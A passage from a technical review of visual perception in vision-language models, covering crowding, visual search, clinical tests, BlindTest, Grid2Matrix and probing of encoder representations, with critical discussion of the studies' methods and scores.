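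*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) also found crowding in every network it tested, and again wider spacing reduced it. In both people and networks, flankers on the line from the centre through the target impaired recognition more than flankers to either side of that line. But in the networks, a flanker nearer the image centre than the target was worse than one farther out, whereas people usually have more trouble with the outer one. Flankers of a kind the network had never learned had unpredictable effects. These differences suggest that different mechanisms can produce the same curve of accuracy against spacing.

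Comparable measurements for vision-language models are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues placed distractors at random distances from the target, so their experiment cannot separate crowding from the difficulty of finding the right label.

### Searching among distractors

Visual search experiments measure another effect of clutter. A red dot among blue dots seems to pop out, and people find it as fast among fifty dots as among five. If the target differs only in its combination of features, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, people take longer with each added item.

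In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) gave such searches to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, and to 90 people who saw the pictures only briefly. The observer had to name the quarter of the image that contained the target, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

In one task, the target was a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target also had its own colour, GPT-4o found it 85% of the time regardless of the number of distractors. When GPT-4o had to rely on shape, or on shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. Claude showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama did poorly overall.

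In another task, GPT-4o had to find the largest circle among up to 49 distractors. It was right 83% of the time when the target was much larger than the others, 72% when it was moderately larger and 43% when it was slightly larger. Its accuracy was independent of the number of distractors only when the target was much larger, so an object pops out only if the difference is large enough.

Among shaded discs that looked like balls, GPT-4o found the odd one out 73% of the time when it seemed to be lit from below and 55% when it seemed to be lit from above. People also did better when it seemed to be lit from below, perhaps because light from below is unusual. But the number of distractors had little effect on any version of the task, so the results gave no evidence of pop-out.

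Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 shape searches improved its accuracy considerably, even with more distractors than the training examples contained. The gain carried over to finding a T among Ls but not to searches that combined shape and colour. At least part of the original limit must have come from how the model used the image, because the training did not make the test images any clearer.

Appendices to the same work show how a model's habit of favouring one answer can look like a blind spot. In the search that combined shape and colour, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the bottom right quarter 95.9% of the time, so it scored 99% on targets there and about 1% on targets in either top quarter. A map of accuracy by position would suggest near-perfect sight in one corner and blindness at the top, when the model was only repeating the same guess.

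Asking for coordinates also produced misleading scores. When Burden and colleagues asked for the exact position of the circle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 39.2% of the hardest trials, usually replying that it could find no target. They scored each refusal as the largest possible error, 566 pixels, so the average error doesn't distinguish refusals from very inaccurate guesses. Llama gave positions outside the image in 52.7% of the easiest trials and only 1.6% of the hardest, so its average error was highest when the target was easiest to see. A tester can detect these problems by counting refusals and impossible answers separately, and by checking how often the model names each region when the target is somewhere else.

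## Clinical and cognitive tests given to vision-language models

A threshold experiment measures one visual ability at a time. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects perception and thought, instead give a patient many short tests and look at the pattern of passes and failures. Vision-language models can follow written instructions and answer in words, so researchers can give them the same tests. Schulze Buschoff and Akata (2025) describe this as treating the models as participants in psychological experiments. Models have shown large and consistent weaknesses on these tests, but a model can fail a test made for people for reasons unrelated to perception.

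### How neuropsychologists identify a deficit

A battery is a set of tests of related abilities. Each test has norms, which give the average score and standard deviation for healthy adults. Clinicians commonly count a score as a significant impairment if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. If healthy scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy people score below that cutoff on any one test. A healthy person who took 50 tests would "fail" about one on average.

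A single low score can have several causes. A patient who can't name a cup in a picture may have poor eyesight, may no longer recognise shapes, or may have lost the word "cup". Clinicians separate these possibilities by looking for dissociations, in which one ability fails while another is spared. If the patient can read small print, poor eyesight is not the cause. If the patient names the cup as soon as they pick it up, they still know the word and what cups are. The remaining explanation is visual agnosia, an inability to recognise things by sight.

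A dissociation in one patient may mean only that the failed test is harder than the other. Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociations, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. If one patient recognises faces but not words, and another recognises words but not faces, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

### Fifty-one tests for three models

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024, and reported the results in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, but the scores below come from the 2025 preprint.

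Five clinical batteries supplied 29 of the tests:

- the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, which ranges from comparing the lengths of two lines to naming overlapping letters and drawings of objects;
- the Leuven Perceptual Organization Screening Test, which asks people to match figures that they have to piece together from dots, textures or broken contours;
- the Leuven Embedded Figures Test, in which a simple figure is hidden inside a more complicated one;
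- the Hooper Visual Organization Test, which shows objects cut into pieces;
- the Dartmouth Face Perception Test, which asks people to match similar faces.

The other 22 tests came from MindSet: Vision, a collection of images based on well-established findings in experimental psychology. Each model saw 1,586 test items in total. For each one, it had to name something, pick the option that matched a target, judge whether two images were the same in some respect, or answer yes or no. The researchers sent every item as a separate request so that earlier items could not influence later ones. They told the models to give one definite answer even if unsure, and counted anything else as wrong.

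Tangtartharakul and Storrs used published norms for 24 tests and recruited 60 people online to provide norms for the rest. They applied the two-standard-deviation rule to 50 tests, leaving out the Hooper test because its norms lack a standard deviation. GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 and Gemini on 16, far more than the one or so expected of a healthy person. GPT-4o and Claude each beat the human average by more than two standard deviations on one test, and Gemini on two.

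The researchers sorted the tests into three levels, with advice from 11 other vision scientists. Low-level tests involve simple properties such as length and orientation, mid-level tests require grouping parts into a figure, and high-level tests involve recognising or classifying objects. On average, the models did slightly better than people on high-level tests. On a scale where 0 means equal to people, they scored 0.39 lower on low-level tests and 0.32 lower on mid-level tests than on high-level ones.

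In a finer breakdown into nine abilities, the models did best relative to people at naming plain outlines, silhouettes, shapes and letters. They did much worse when objects overlapped or hid one another (a difference of 0.70), when they had to judge simple properties such as length or size (0.46), and when an object appeared in an unusual style, such as dotted contours or texture alone (0.46).

This profile would be strange in a patient. Storrs, quoted by the University of Auckland, says people with selective visual problems usually struggle with complex things such as faces. A person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex, but that condition usually affects object recognition too. A few case reports describe people who recognise real objects but can't identify geometric shapes or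 separate overlapping ones.

### Other reasons for a low score

The three models had very similar profiles, with correlations above 0.79 between each pair. So there was no double dissociation, and the simple tests may just be harder for any model trained in this way. Human norms can't rule this out, because they measure only how hard the tests are for people.

The form of the answer could also explain part of the contrast. As Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge, most of the naming tests were in the high-level group, where the models did well. Naming favours a system trained on vast numbers of captioned pictures and disadvantages people, who sometimes recognise an object but can't find the word for it. In many of the other tests, the model had to compare two or more images, often of shapes that have no name. A model might register two unfamiliar shapes accurately and still fail to compare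 them.

The overlapping-letter test avoids most of these problems. Models named three letters set side by side in one version and three partly overlapping letters in the other, with the same instructions and vocabulary. They matched people on the separate letters but did considerably worse on the overlapping ones, and the same happened with simple shapes. The overlap must have caused the drop in performance, but the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model failed to separate the letters.

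The instructions may explain some of the other failures. According to the supplement, all 11 Leuven perceptual-organisation tests used a prompt stating that the line drawing in the target was embedded in one of the three options. This is the instruction for the embedded-figures test, and it doesn't fit tests that ask for the best match to a pattern of dots or textures. The prompt may be a misprint in the supplement, but if the models received it, their scores on those tests are hard to interpret.

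The same 11 tests have only five items each because their designers wanted a quick check for patients. With three options per item, someone guessing gets none or one right 46% of the time. All three models scored below chance on one of these tests, matching shapes with hidden contours, but five items are too few to show that they did worse than guessing.

The other test on which all three models scored below chance involves partly hidden shapes. The target is apparently a square covering part of a circle, or the reverse. One option shows both shapes complete, and the other shows the covered shape with a notch cut out where the two meet. People tend to choose the complete shapes, because they see the circle as continuing behind the square, and Tangtartharakul and Storrs scored that choice as correct. But the notched version is arguably closer to what is printed on the page, and a model that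 consistently chooses it must have detected the notch. A low score here means the model interprets the picture differently from people, so it is not evidence of a blind spot.

The two-standard-deviation rule exaggerates models' weaknesses on easy tests and hides their strengths. Suppose healthy adults average 29 out of 30 on a test, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that scores 26, or 87%, counts as "impaired" even though it can plainly do the task. No model can beat people by two standard deviations, because that would take 31 points. The size of the shortfall is more informative than a count of impairments.

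Seeing the test images in training would mostly have raised the models' scores. Tangtartharakul and Storrs scanned or redrew six tests from batteries that are not available online and generated another 22 themselves, so the models can't have memorised those 28. But the embedded figures are in a public archive. A model that had seen them with their answers could have passed without using the image, so the study may have missed some deficits.

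### BlindTest

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, the best-known test of simple vision in these models. Eye exams inspired the test, but it doesn't use standard eye charts. Answers to those are available online, and GPT-4o already did very well on them, probably because they show separate symbols. The researchers suspected that models would struggle when simple shapes touched, overlapped or lay close together, so they designed seven tasks to test this. The table has two rows for counting overlapping shapes, one for circles and one for pentagons. The averages are for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

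| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two bent lines (0 to 2) | 33.33% | 56.84% | 75.36% |
| Decide whether two discs touch or overlap | 50.00% | 86.70% | 90.82% |
| Name the letter inside a red oval | 5.77% | 79.36% | 87.88% |
| Count overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 39.44% | 66.46% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 30.99% | 77.71% |
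| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.00% | 74.99% | 92.08% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55% | 47.35% | 74.26% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33.33% | 48.90% | 58.19% |
| Average | 24.00% | 58.07% | 77.84% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect people to score 100%. Their detailed results are more interesting than the paper's title, which suggests that the models see nothing.

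In the task with two discs, GPT-4o was right at least 97% of the time when the discs overlapped. When a gap of 5% of a disc's diameter separated them, it was right only 18% of the time, usually answering that they touched. Its accuracy rose to about 50% at a gap of 15% and 96% at a gap of 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake of missing overlaps. It was right only 64% of the time when the discs overlapped by 5%, but always right when the gap was at least 15%.

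Both models' answers changed with the gap, so both detected it to some extent. But GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" and Claude towards "no", and accuracy alone doesn't separate this bias from how well each model sees the gap. The bias also depended on the wording. Claude scored 86.46% when asked whether the discs were "overlapping" and 95.18% when asked whether they were "touching". The models did about equally well at all three image sizes, so low resolution probably doesn't explain their errors.

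Prior knowledge also led to errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the correct answer for five overlapping circles, but almost never for six to nine. Of its wrong answers for more than five circles, 99.74% were "5". Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the model's familiarity with the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings in two rows, like the circles in the test. If they are right, Gemini's perfect score on five circles is poor evidence that it counted them.

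In the letter task, all the models could spell out the whole word with the red oval drawn on it, so the letters were legible. But they misidentified which letter the oval surrounded, often choosing a neighbouring letter. They scored up to 13 points higher on two real words than on a random string, which suggests that knowing the word helped them guess.

The models counted rows and columns less accurately in empty grids than in grids with a word in every cell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 59.84% of empty grids and 88.68% of filled ones, and GPT-4o on 26.13% and 53.03%. The lines were equally visible in both versions. A model may count words more easily than cells, or its training data may have included few empty tables.

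### Did the models understand the questions?

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked this by making the pictures easier while keeping the questions the same. They put one to three spaces between the letters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the circled letter correctly 95% of the time. They also moved the circles and pentagons apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. The older Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 96%.

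The Claude models' improvement with separate circles shows that they could count to nine and understood the question. A large, central object serves as the same control in a position map. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained little from the extra space because it still tended to answer "5", and the largest open model, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, counted separate circles correctly only 72% of the time. Those two models seem to have trouble with counting as well as with overlap.

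Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step didn't raise the scores. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models had understood the questions.

To find out where the information was lost, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, which uses a SigLIP encoder, and Phi-3.5 4.2B, which uses a CLIP encoder. The probes classified whether two discs touched and how many times two lines crossed. They were at least 99.47% accurate, using vectors from before or after the projector. The researchers conclude that the encoders capture enough detail but the language models fail to turn it into the right answer.

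That is convincing for these two tasks and models. The researchers expect larger and commercial models to have at least as much information in their encoders, which is plausible but untested. They didn't probe the counting of overlapping shapes, where the models did worst. A probe also learns from thousands of labelled pictures of exactly the kind it is tested on, whereas the language model has to answer without such practice. Fan and colleagues got a different result for LLaVA-1.5, where most of what a probe could read before the projector was unreadable after it, so the weak stage may vary between models.

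Another comparison supports their explanation. LLaVA-OneVision combines the same kind of encoder with a language model of either 0.5 billion or 72 billion parameters. The version with the larger language model was much better at naming the circled letter, so the encoder can't have been what limited the smaller version.

### How much of the gap has closed

A later version of the BlindTest paper adds Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 72.75%. This closed about a third of the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro's 58.48% and a perfect score. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall but higher at counting line crossings, where it reached 85.44%.

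Extra reasoning didn't help. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that writes out its reasoning before answering averaged 71.59%, and its score on line crossings fell to 77.50%. QVQ, an open reasoning model, scored 11.65 points lower than Qwen2-VL, its counterpart without extended reasoning. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues point out that this reasoning takes place in text. More of it will not necessarily correct an initial misreading of the picture.

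These models are much less capable than those of 2026, so their BlindTest scores can't show what current models see. More recent evidence on similar abilities comes from a different kind of test.

### Questions that students chose because models failed them

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course in October 2025 to propose five questions each that people would find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers received about 287 questions, removed duplicates and any that were too easy for models or too hard for people, and kept 235. They use "blind spot" very loosely, for any surprising failure. For example, some questions involve repeating a string of digits exactly 31 times, and others ask for a picture rather than an answer.

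Only 43 questions include an image and require a text answer. The table compares several models on those 43 and on the 21 questions about counting visible objects. Each model answered every question four times.

| Model | Image questions, average accuracy | Image questions answered correctly at least once | Counting, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 76.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% | 83.7% | 59.5% |
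| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 74.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 51.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 44.2% | 29.8% |

No model exceeded 60% on counting. (Santelmo and colleagues give the best score as 57.14% in their text, but their detailed results list Gemini 3 Flash at 59.52%.) The best score for recognising attributes and patterns was lower, at 41.67%, but that group has only six questions. By comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 84% on the text-only questions.

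With 21 questions, a score of 57% has a standard error of about 11 points. Asking each question four times doesn't reduce that error much, because it adds no new pictures. The counting scores of the four best models are too close to rank.

The repeated answers also help locate blind spots, because a blind spot is a systematic failure. Gemini 3 Flash gave 61 wrong answers to the image questions. Of these, 33 were on questions that it got right on another attempt, and 28 came from seven questions that it failed all four times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 57 wrong answers, but 40 of them came from ten questions that it failed every time. It therefore has more questions to examine for blind spots, even though its average score is higher. The next step would be to redraw the picture in each question that a model always failed, with the objects larger or further apart, as in BlindTest, to see whether the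 failure is visual.

Santelmo and colleagues collected the questions from students who were looking for failures, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model miscounts 40% of the objects in ordinary pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the students were trying to defeat two particular chatbots, so the set may reflect the weaknesses of those two and miss others.

Selecting questions that a model failed also makes progress look faster than it was. A model that fails a question once may have failed by chance, and it will tend to do better when asked again even if it hasn't changed. Any model the students used therefore starts from an artificially low score. The 21-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is probably real, but part of it may come from this effect.

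The study has no human baseline. The students and researchers judged the questions easy for people, but counting many small or partly hidden objects can be tedious, and people make mistakes. The models had no tools, so they couldn't crop and enlarge part of a picture, and they ran at medium reasoning effort where that setting was adjustable. The newest models in the study that accept images date from April 2026 and are older than some of those in Vohra and Xu's eye exam.

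### What the colour plates test

An Ishihara plate is a disc of coloured dots, some of which form a number. On many plates, people with normal colour vision see one number, while people with red-green colour deficiency see a different number or none. Eye doctors use the plates to diagnose the deficiency, so giving them to vision-language models might seem to test whether the models are colour-blind.

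Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, tested whether a model can work out what a person with a colour deficiency would see. This ability matters for a system that gives directions or explains a chart to such a person. They examined the models' written answers, confidence and internal representations. The models had factual knowledge about colour deficiency and could describe the test, but they failed to reproduce what affected people see and defaulted to normal colour perception.

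A colour-blind model would probably do nearly the reverse, missing the number that people with normal vision see. Hayashi and colleagues report that the models fail to take another person's point of view, but this failure doesn't identify any colours that the models can't tell apart.

Normal answers on the standard colour-blindness plates don't prove that a model's colour vision is normal, because the plates and their answers are widely published and the model may have memorised them. To test for colour blindness, a researcher would need to generate new plates with random numbers and randomly vary the brightness of the dots, so that only colour could reveal the number. Each number should also appear on a plate with an obvious colour difference, to check that the model can read digits made of dots. The researcher could then reduce the colour difference step by step to find the smallest one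 the model can detect for each pair of colours.

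## Internal measurements: the stage at which visual content is lost

When a vision-language model miscounts overlapping circles, the encoder may have merged them, the projector between the encoder and the language model may have dropped the detail, or the language model may have received adequate information and used it badly. Researchers can't tell from the wrong count alone which of these happened, so they measure and alter the model's internal vectors. Most of this work is limited to open models because it requires access to those vectors.

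### Probes at successive stages

One way to find the stage is to train similar probes at several points in the model and see where their accuracy drops. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did this with BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and two versions of LLaVA. They probed the encoder's output, the projector's output and the vectors of the language model's answer, and they also scored the written answer. The questions listed the possible answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

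| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Answer probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.7% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Bird species | 6.7% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Dog breeds | 6.7% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting (1 to 4) | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

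For birds and dogs, a probe could still read the right category from the projector's output, but the language model rarely produced it. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that joins the two parts, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. A larger language model only partly closed the gap. LLaVA-NeXT's score for written answers on dog breeds rose from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the projector probe stayed at about 87%.

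Naming dog breeds is a poor test of sight, though, because someone who has never learned the names would fail even with perfect eyesight. Counting is closer to a test of perception, and the loss after the projector was much smaller for counting.

The projector results also conflict with *V2R-Bench*, in which Fan and colleagues' probe recognised almost no objects after the same model's projector. The two groups used different images, but a projector that preserves the difference between two albatross species can hardly erase every difference between common objects. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each group built its probes.

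### When a probe finds too little

In the last row of the table, accuracy rises from the encoder to the answer. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the arrangement of objects and that the language model makes up for part of the loss. But the language model sees the picture only through the encoder. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, and let $V$, $P$ and $R$ be the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model. If the wording of the question gives no clue to $Y$, then

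$$I(Y;V) \geq I(Y;P) \geq I(Y;R)$$

where $I(Y;V)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much $V$ reveals about $Y$. A later stage can make information easier to read, but it can't add any.

The language model could still have guessed the arrangement from what is usual in the world, so Chandhok and colleagues gave the questions to Vicuna, a language model, without the pictures. It scored 25.6%, no better than chance. The encoder's output must therefore have contained position information that the probe missed, so a low probe score may mean only that the probe was unsuitable. The probe probably missed the information because they averaged the vectors of all the patches before training it, which removes most of the record of which patch each vector came from.

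### When a probe finds too much

A high score can also mislead, because the probe may learn a skill in training that the model lacks. Researchers use control tasks to check for this. Chandhok and colleagues retrained their probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT fell to about chance. They take this as support for the method, but the control was almost bound to give that result, because no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for new images. A harder check would be to train the same probe on an encoder with random weights. If it did nearly as well there, the original score would be weak evidence of what the encoder had learned.

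Even a sound probe shows only that information is available, not whether the model uses it. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a probe could read from the visual tokens which of two objects was nearer, even when the model's answer followed a misleading cue. When the experimenters wrote the probe's direction back into those tokens, the answers shifted. Changing the internal values can therefore show whether they affect the answer.

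### Swapping and steering internal values

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, used such interventions to study questions about left and right. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, copied some of the internal values from the mirrored run into the original run at one layer, and let the model finish. They measured the effect as

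$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and a shift of 1 means that the model answered as if it had received the mirrored photograph.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers and almost none in later layers, where the text tokens had the main effect. In a narrow band of middle layers, swapping only the tokens of the object's name changed the answer. Kang and colleagues infer that the model attaches a location to the object's name, such as "dog", and then works with that word.

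To isolate that location signal, they placed objects at 16 positions in artificial images and recorded the vector of the object's name each time. They subtracted the object's average over all positions and then averaged the remainders over many objects. They call the result for each position a spatial ID:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi_n(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_n\right]$$

Here $\phi_n(i,j)$ is the vector for object $n$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\bar{\phi}_n$ is its average over the grid.

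Across 11 models, adding the ID for the wrong side and subtracting the ID for the correct side reversed the preferred answer in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same size reversed it in 29.5%. This comparison is essential because any large disturbance can flip an answer that has only two options.

Kang and colleagues then used the IDs to diagnose the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 11B. When either model answered wrongly, its IDs tended to put the objects on the wrong sides. The later reasoning was consistent with those locations, so the error must have arisen earlier.

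To find the stage at which the failure occurred, researchers blurred either the object in question or other parts of the photograph and measured the effect on the answer. LLaVA's wrong answers tended to depend more on regions away from the object than its right answers did. The researchers concluded that LLaVA's encoder had failed to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they attributed its failures to the later step that attaches locations to words.

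They call these conclusions preliminary, and the one about LLaVA's encoder is particularly uncertain. Blurring changes the pixels, and the test measures the final answer, so every stage of the model affects the result. If the encoder had represented the dog correctly but the language model had linked the word "dog" to the wrong patch, the answer would also have depended on the wrong region. For Llama, finding no difference is weak evidence for any particular stage. A more direct test would be to train a probe to detect the object from the encoder's output on other photographs, then test it on the failed ones.

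The location signal seems useful. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on artificial scenes, with an extra penalty for wrong spatial IDs at layer 11. After 3,200 steps, it answered 91% of left-right questions about photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a model trained without the penalty.

### Mirroring only the position code

Cui and colleagues traced the direction information further back, to the encoder's position code. They reversed only the code's column numbers and left every pixel in place. If the model then answers as it does for a mirrored photograph, changing the position code is enough to change the answer. Removing the code could have shown only that the code is necessary.

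In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3-VL 4B and InternVL3 2B, the reversal reproduced the mirrored answer on 84.3% to 93.2% of the left-right questions in the CV-Bench test. Reversing the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right on both the original and the flipped photograph. In these models, left-right information comes mostly from the encoder.

Part of the effect comes from disruption, since shifting the code by half the image without mirroring it also flipped most answers. When Cui and colleagues shuffled the columns at random, the share of answers that flipped was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher for shuffles that happened to reverse the order of the two objects than for those that kept it. That difference is better evidence than the headline percentages that the model follows the order of the objects.

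Identifying which side an object is on is also a different task from detecting it. These results do not show whether pooling or causal attention makes some parts of an image harder to perceive.

### Copying a coloured grid

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests perception with a task that needs almost no reasoning. The model sees a square grid of solid colours and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the matching grid of numbers. The image is always 512 by 512 pixels, and the grids range from very small to 64 by 64 cells. Because the colours are random, the model can't guess a cell from its neighbours or from knowledge of the world.

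The table shows the share of three-colour grids that each commercial model copied perfectly, with the share of cells it got right in brackets. Guessing would get about 33% of cells right.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 9 by 9 | 12 by 12 | 20 by 20 | 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3% (99.9%) | 0% (65.6%) | 0% (41.5%) | 0% (33.7%) | 0% (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% (100%) | 97.3% (100%) | 94.3% (100%) | 0% (64.4%) | 0% (34.1%) |
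| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% (100%) | 97.3% (100%) | 69.7% (99.2%) | 0% (87.8%) | 0% (38.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 47.3% (84.3%) | 0% (35.0%) |

Zhang and colleagues stress how suddenly the perfect copies disappear. Some of this drop occurs because larger grids have more cells to get wrong. A model with a constant 1% error rate per cell would copy 91% of 3 by 3 grids perfectly ($0.99^9$), but only 44% of 9 by 9 grids and 2% of 20 by 20 grids. The cell scores are more informative, and they also fall sharply. GPT-5-mini went from almost no errors at 6 by 6 to getting a third of the cells wrong at 9 by 9, where each cell is still 57 pixels wide.

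Poor vision can't explain GPT-5-mini's 0% cell accuracy on the largest grids, because random colours would score 33%. The scoring gave no credit for replies that the software couldn't read as a grid. The protocol also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and a 32 by 32 matrix contains 1,024 numbers and 1,023 commas before counting brackets, so some replies may have been cut off.

Open models began failing at smaller grid sizes. InternVL3.5 8B copied 62% of 6 by 6 grids perfectly and no 9 by 9 grids. Qwen3-VL 8B did worse, although its published scores on small grids can't all be right. One table lists no perfect copies of 4 by 4 grids but 96.6% of cells correct. If every 16-cell grid had at least one mistake, at most 93.75% of cells could be correct.

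### What the encoder kept

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small classifier, or probe, for each of the two open models to read each cell's colour from the encoder's output. On 32 by 32 grids, both probes read essentially every cell correctly, although the complete models had already fallen to about 35% on 12 by 12 grids. At 48 by 48, the InternVL probe still scored 98.75% and the Qwen probe 72.31%.

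They call this gap "digital agnosia", by analogy with visual agnosia, because the encoder captures details that are missing from the written answer. They cite a similar earlier result, *Hidden in plain sight* by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), which found that vision-language models often fail to use the information their own encoders capture about depth and about which points in two pictures correspond.

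The comparison favours the probe, however. The probe was trained on 8,000 grids, while the model was given only an instruction. The software also aligned the encoder's output with the grid, so the probe didn't have to locate a cell such as row 7, column 9, or track its position while writing 144 numbers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect errors in copying rather than perception. Marking one cell and asking the model for that cell's colour would test perception with much less need to locate cells and track position.

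Several of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the models fail largely because they lose their place in the grid. The open models' accuracy fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they wrote the numbers. Adding colours made the probes less accurate but sometimes helped the complete models. On 6 by 6 grids, Qwen's cell score rose from 69.6% with three colours to 82.2% with ten, even though more colours made guessing harder. Zhang and colleagues suspect that varied colours give the model landmarks, while large patches of one colour make it lose its place. If so, the failure is more like skipping a line while copying a table than like agnosia.

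The results for white cells support the same conclusion. The probes identified white most easily, but when grids were too large for the complete models, their accuracy on white was among the first to fall. The models may have learned to ignore white because it is usually the background in documents and charts.

The loss could also have occurred between the encoder and the language model, because the probes read the vectors before a step that merges neighbouring tokens. In Qwen, that step reduces 1,024 tokens to 256. This still leaves more than one token for each cell of a 12 by 12 grid, so there is no obvious reason why merging would destroy the colours, but only a probe placed after that step could show whether it does.

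### Weak cells inside the encoder

On very dense grids, the encoders had blind spots of their own. At 64 by 64 cells, the InternVL probe was more accurate near the borders and along the vertical midline than elsewhere. The Qwen probe did well near the corners and poorly in several scattered clumps. These weak regions stayed in place when Zhang and colleagues changed the grid size or the number of colours, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

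Many of the weak areas existed before the encoders became part of a vision-language model. Further training with the language model raised the Qwen encoder's score on 32 by 32 grids from 75.39% to 100%, but weak areas remained in similar locations on the densest grids. A tester could therefore check an encoder for blind spots before anyone builds a larger model on it.

Accuracy also depends on how the cells line up with the patches. It peaks at 32 cells per row, where each cell fills exactly one 16-pixel patch. With slightly more or fewer, some cells straddle a boundary and share their patches with cells of other colours. The probe tends to recover the colour that covers most of a patch and to miss the others.

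A 64 by 64 grid also lines up with the patches, but it scored lower than some misaligned grids of nearly the same size, such as 62 by 62 or 65 by 65. In the 64 by 64 grid, each patch holds four cells, so every cell touches a patch boundary on two sides. In the misaligned grids, some cells lie inside a patch without touching its boundary, and these easier cells raise the average score.

In threshold experiments on printed numbers, a different Zhang and colleagues found that a vertical patch boundary through a number often helped. The two results are compatible because the numbers were printed on white paper, so splitting one across two patches gave it more tokens without mixing it with anything else. A coloured cell on a boundary shares both patches with its neighbours.

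Neither a better encoder nor a bigger language model reliably closed the gap. InternVL3.5 38B has a much larger encoder than the 14B version, and its probe scored higher on dense grids. But the complete 38B model got only 39.56% of cells right on 12 by 12 grids, compared with 46.15% for the 14B model. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 32B model copied grids best, even though its encoder retains less detail than the 4B model's.

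### Removing the evidence

A removal test applies the idea of an occlusion test to the part of the image that should determine the answer, and it needs no access to the model's weights. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*, mainly on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a certain object.

When Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 4B lost only about 3% in accuracy. They point out that the encoder has already mixed information between patches by that stage, so the remaining tokens may also describe the areas whose tokens were deleted. They therefore also blacked out 75% of the image itself. Accuracy fell from 94–98% to 76–81%, which they consider a small drop for so much damage.

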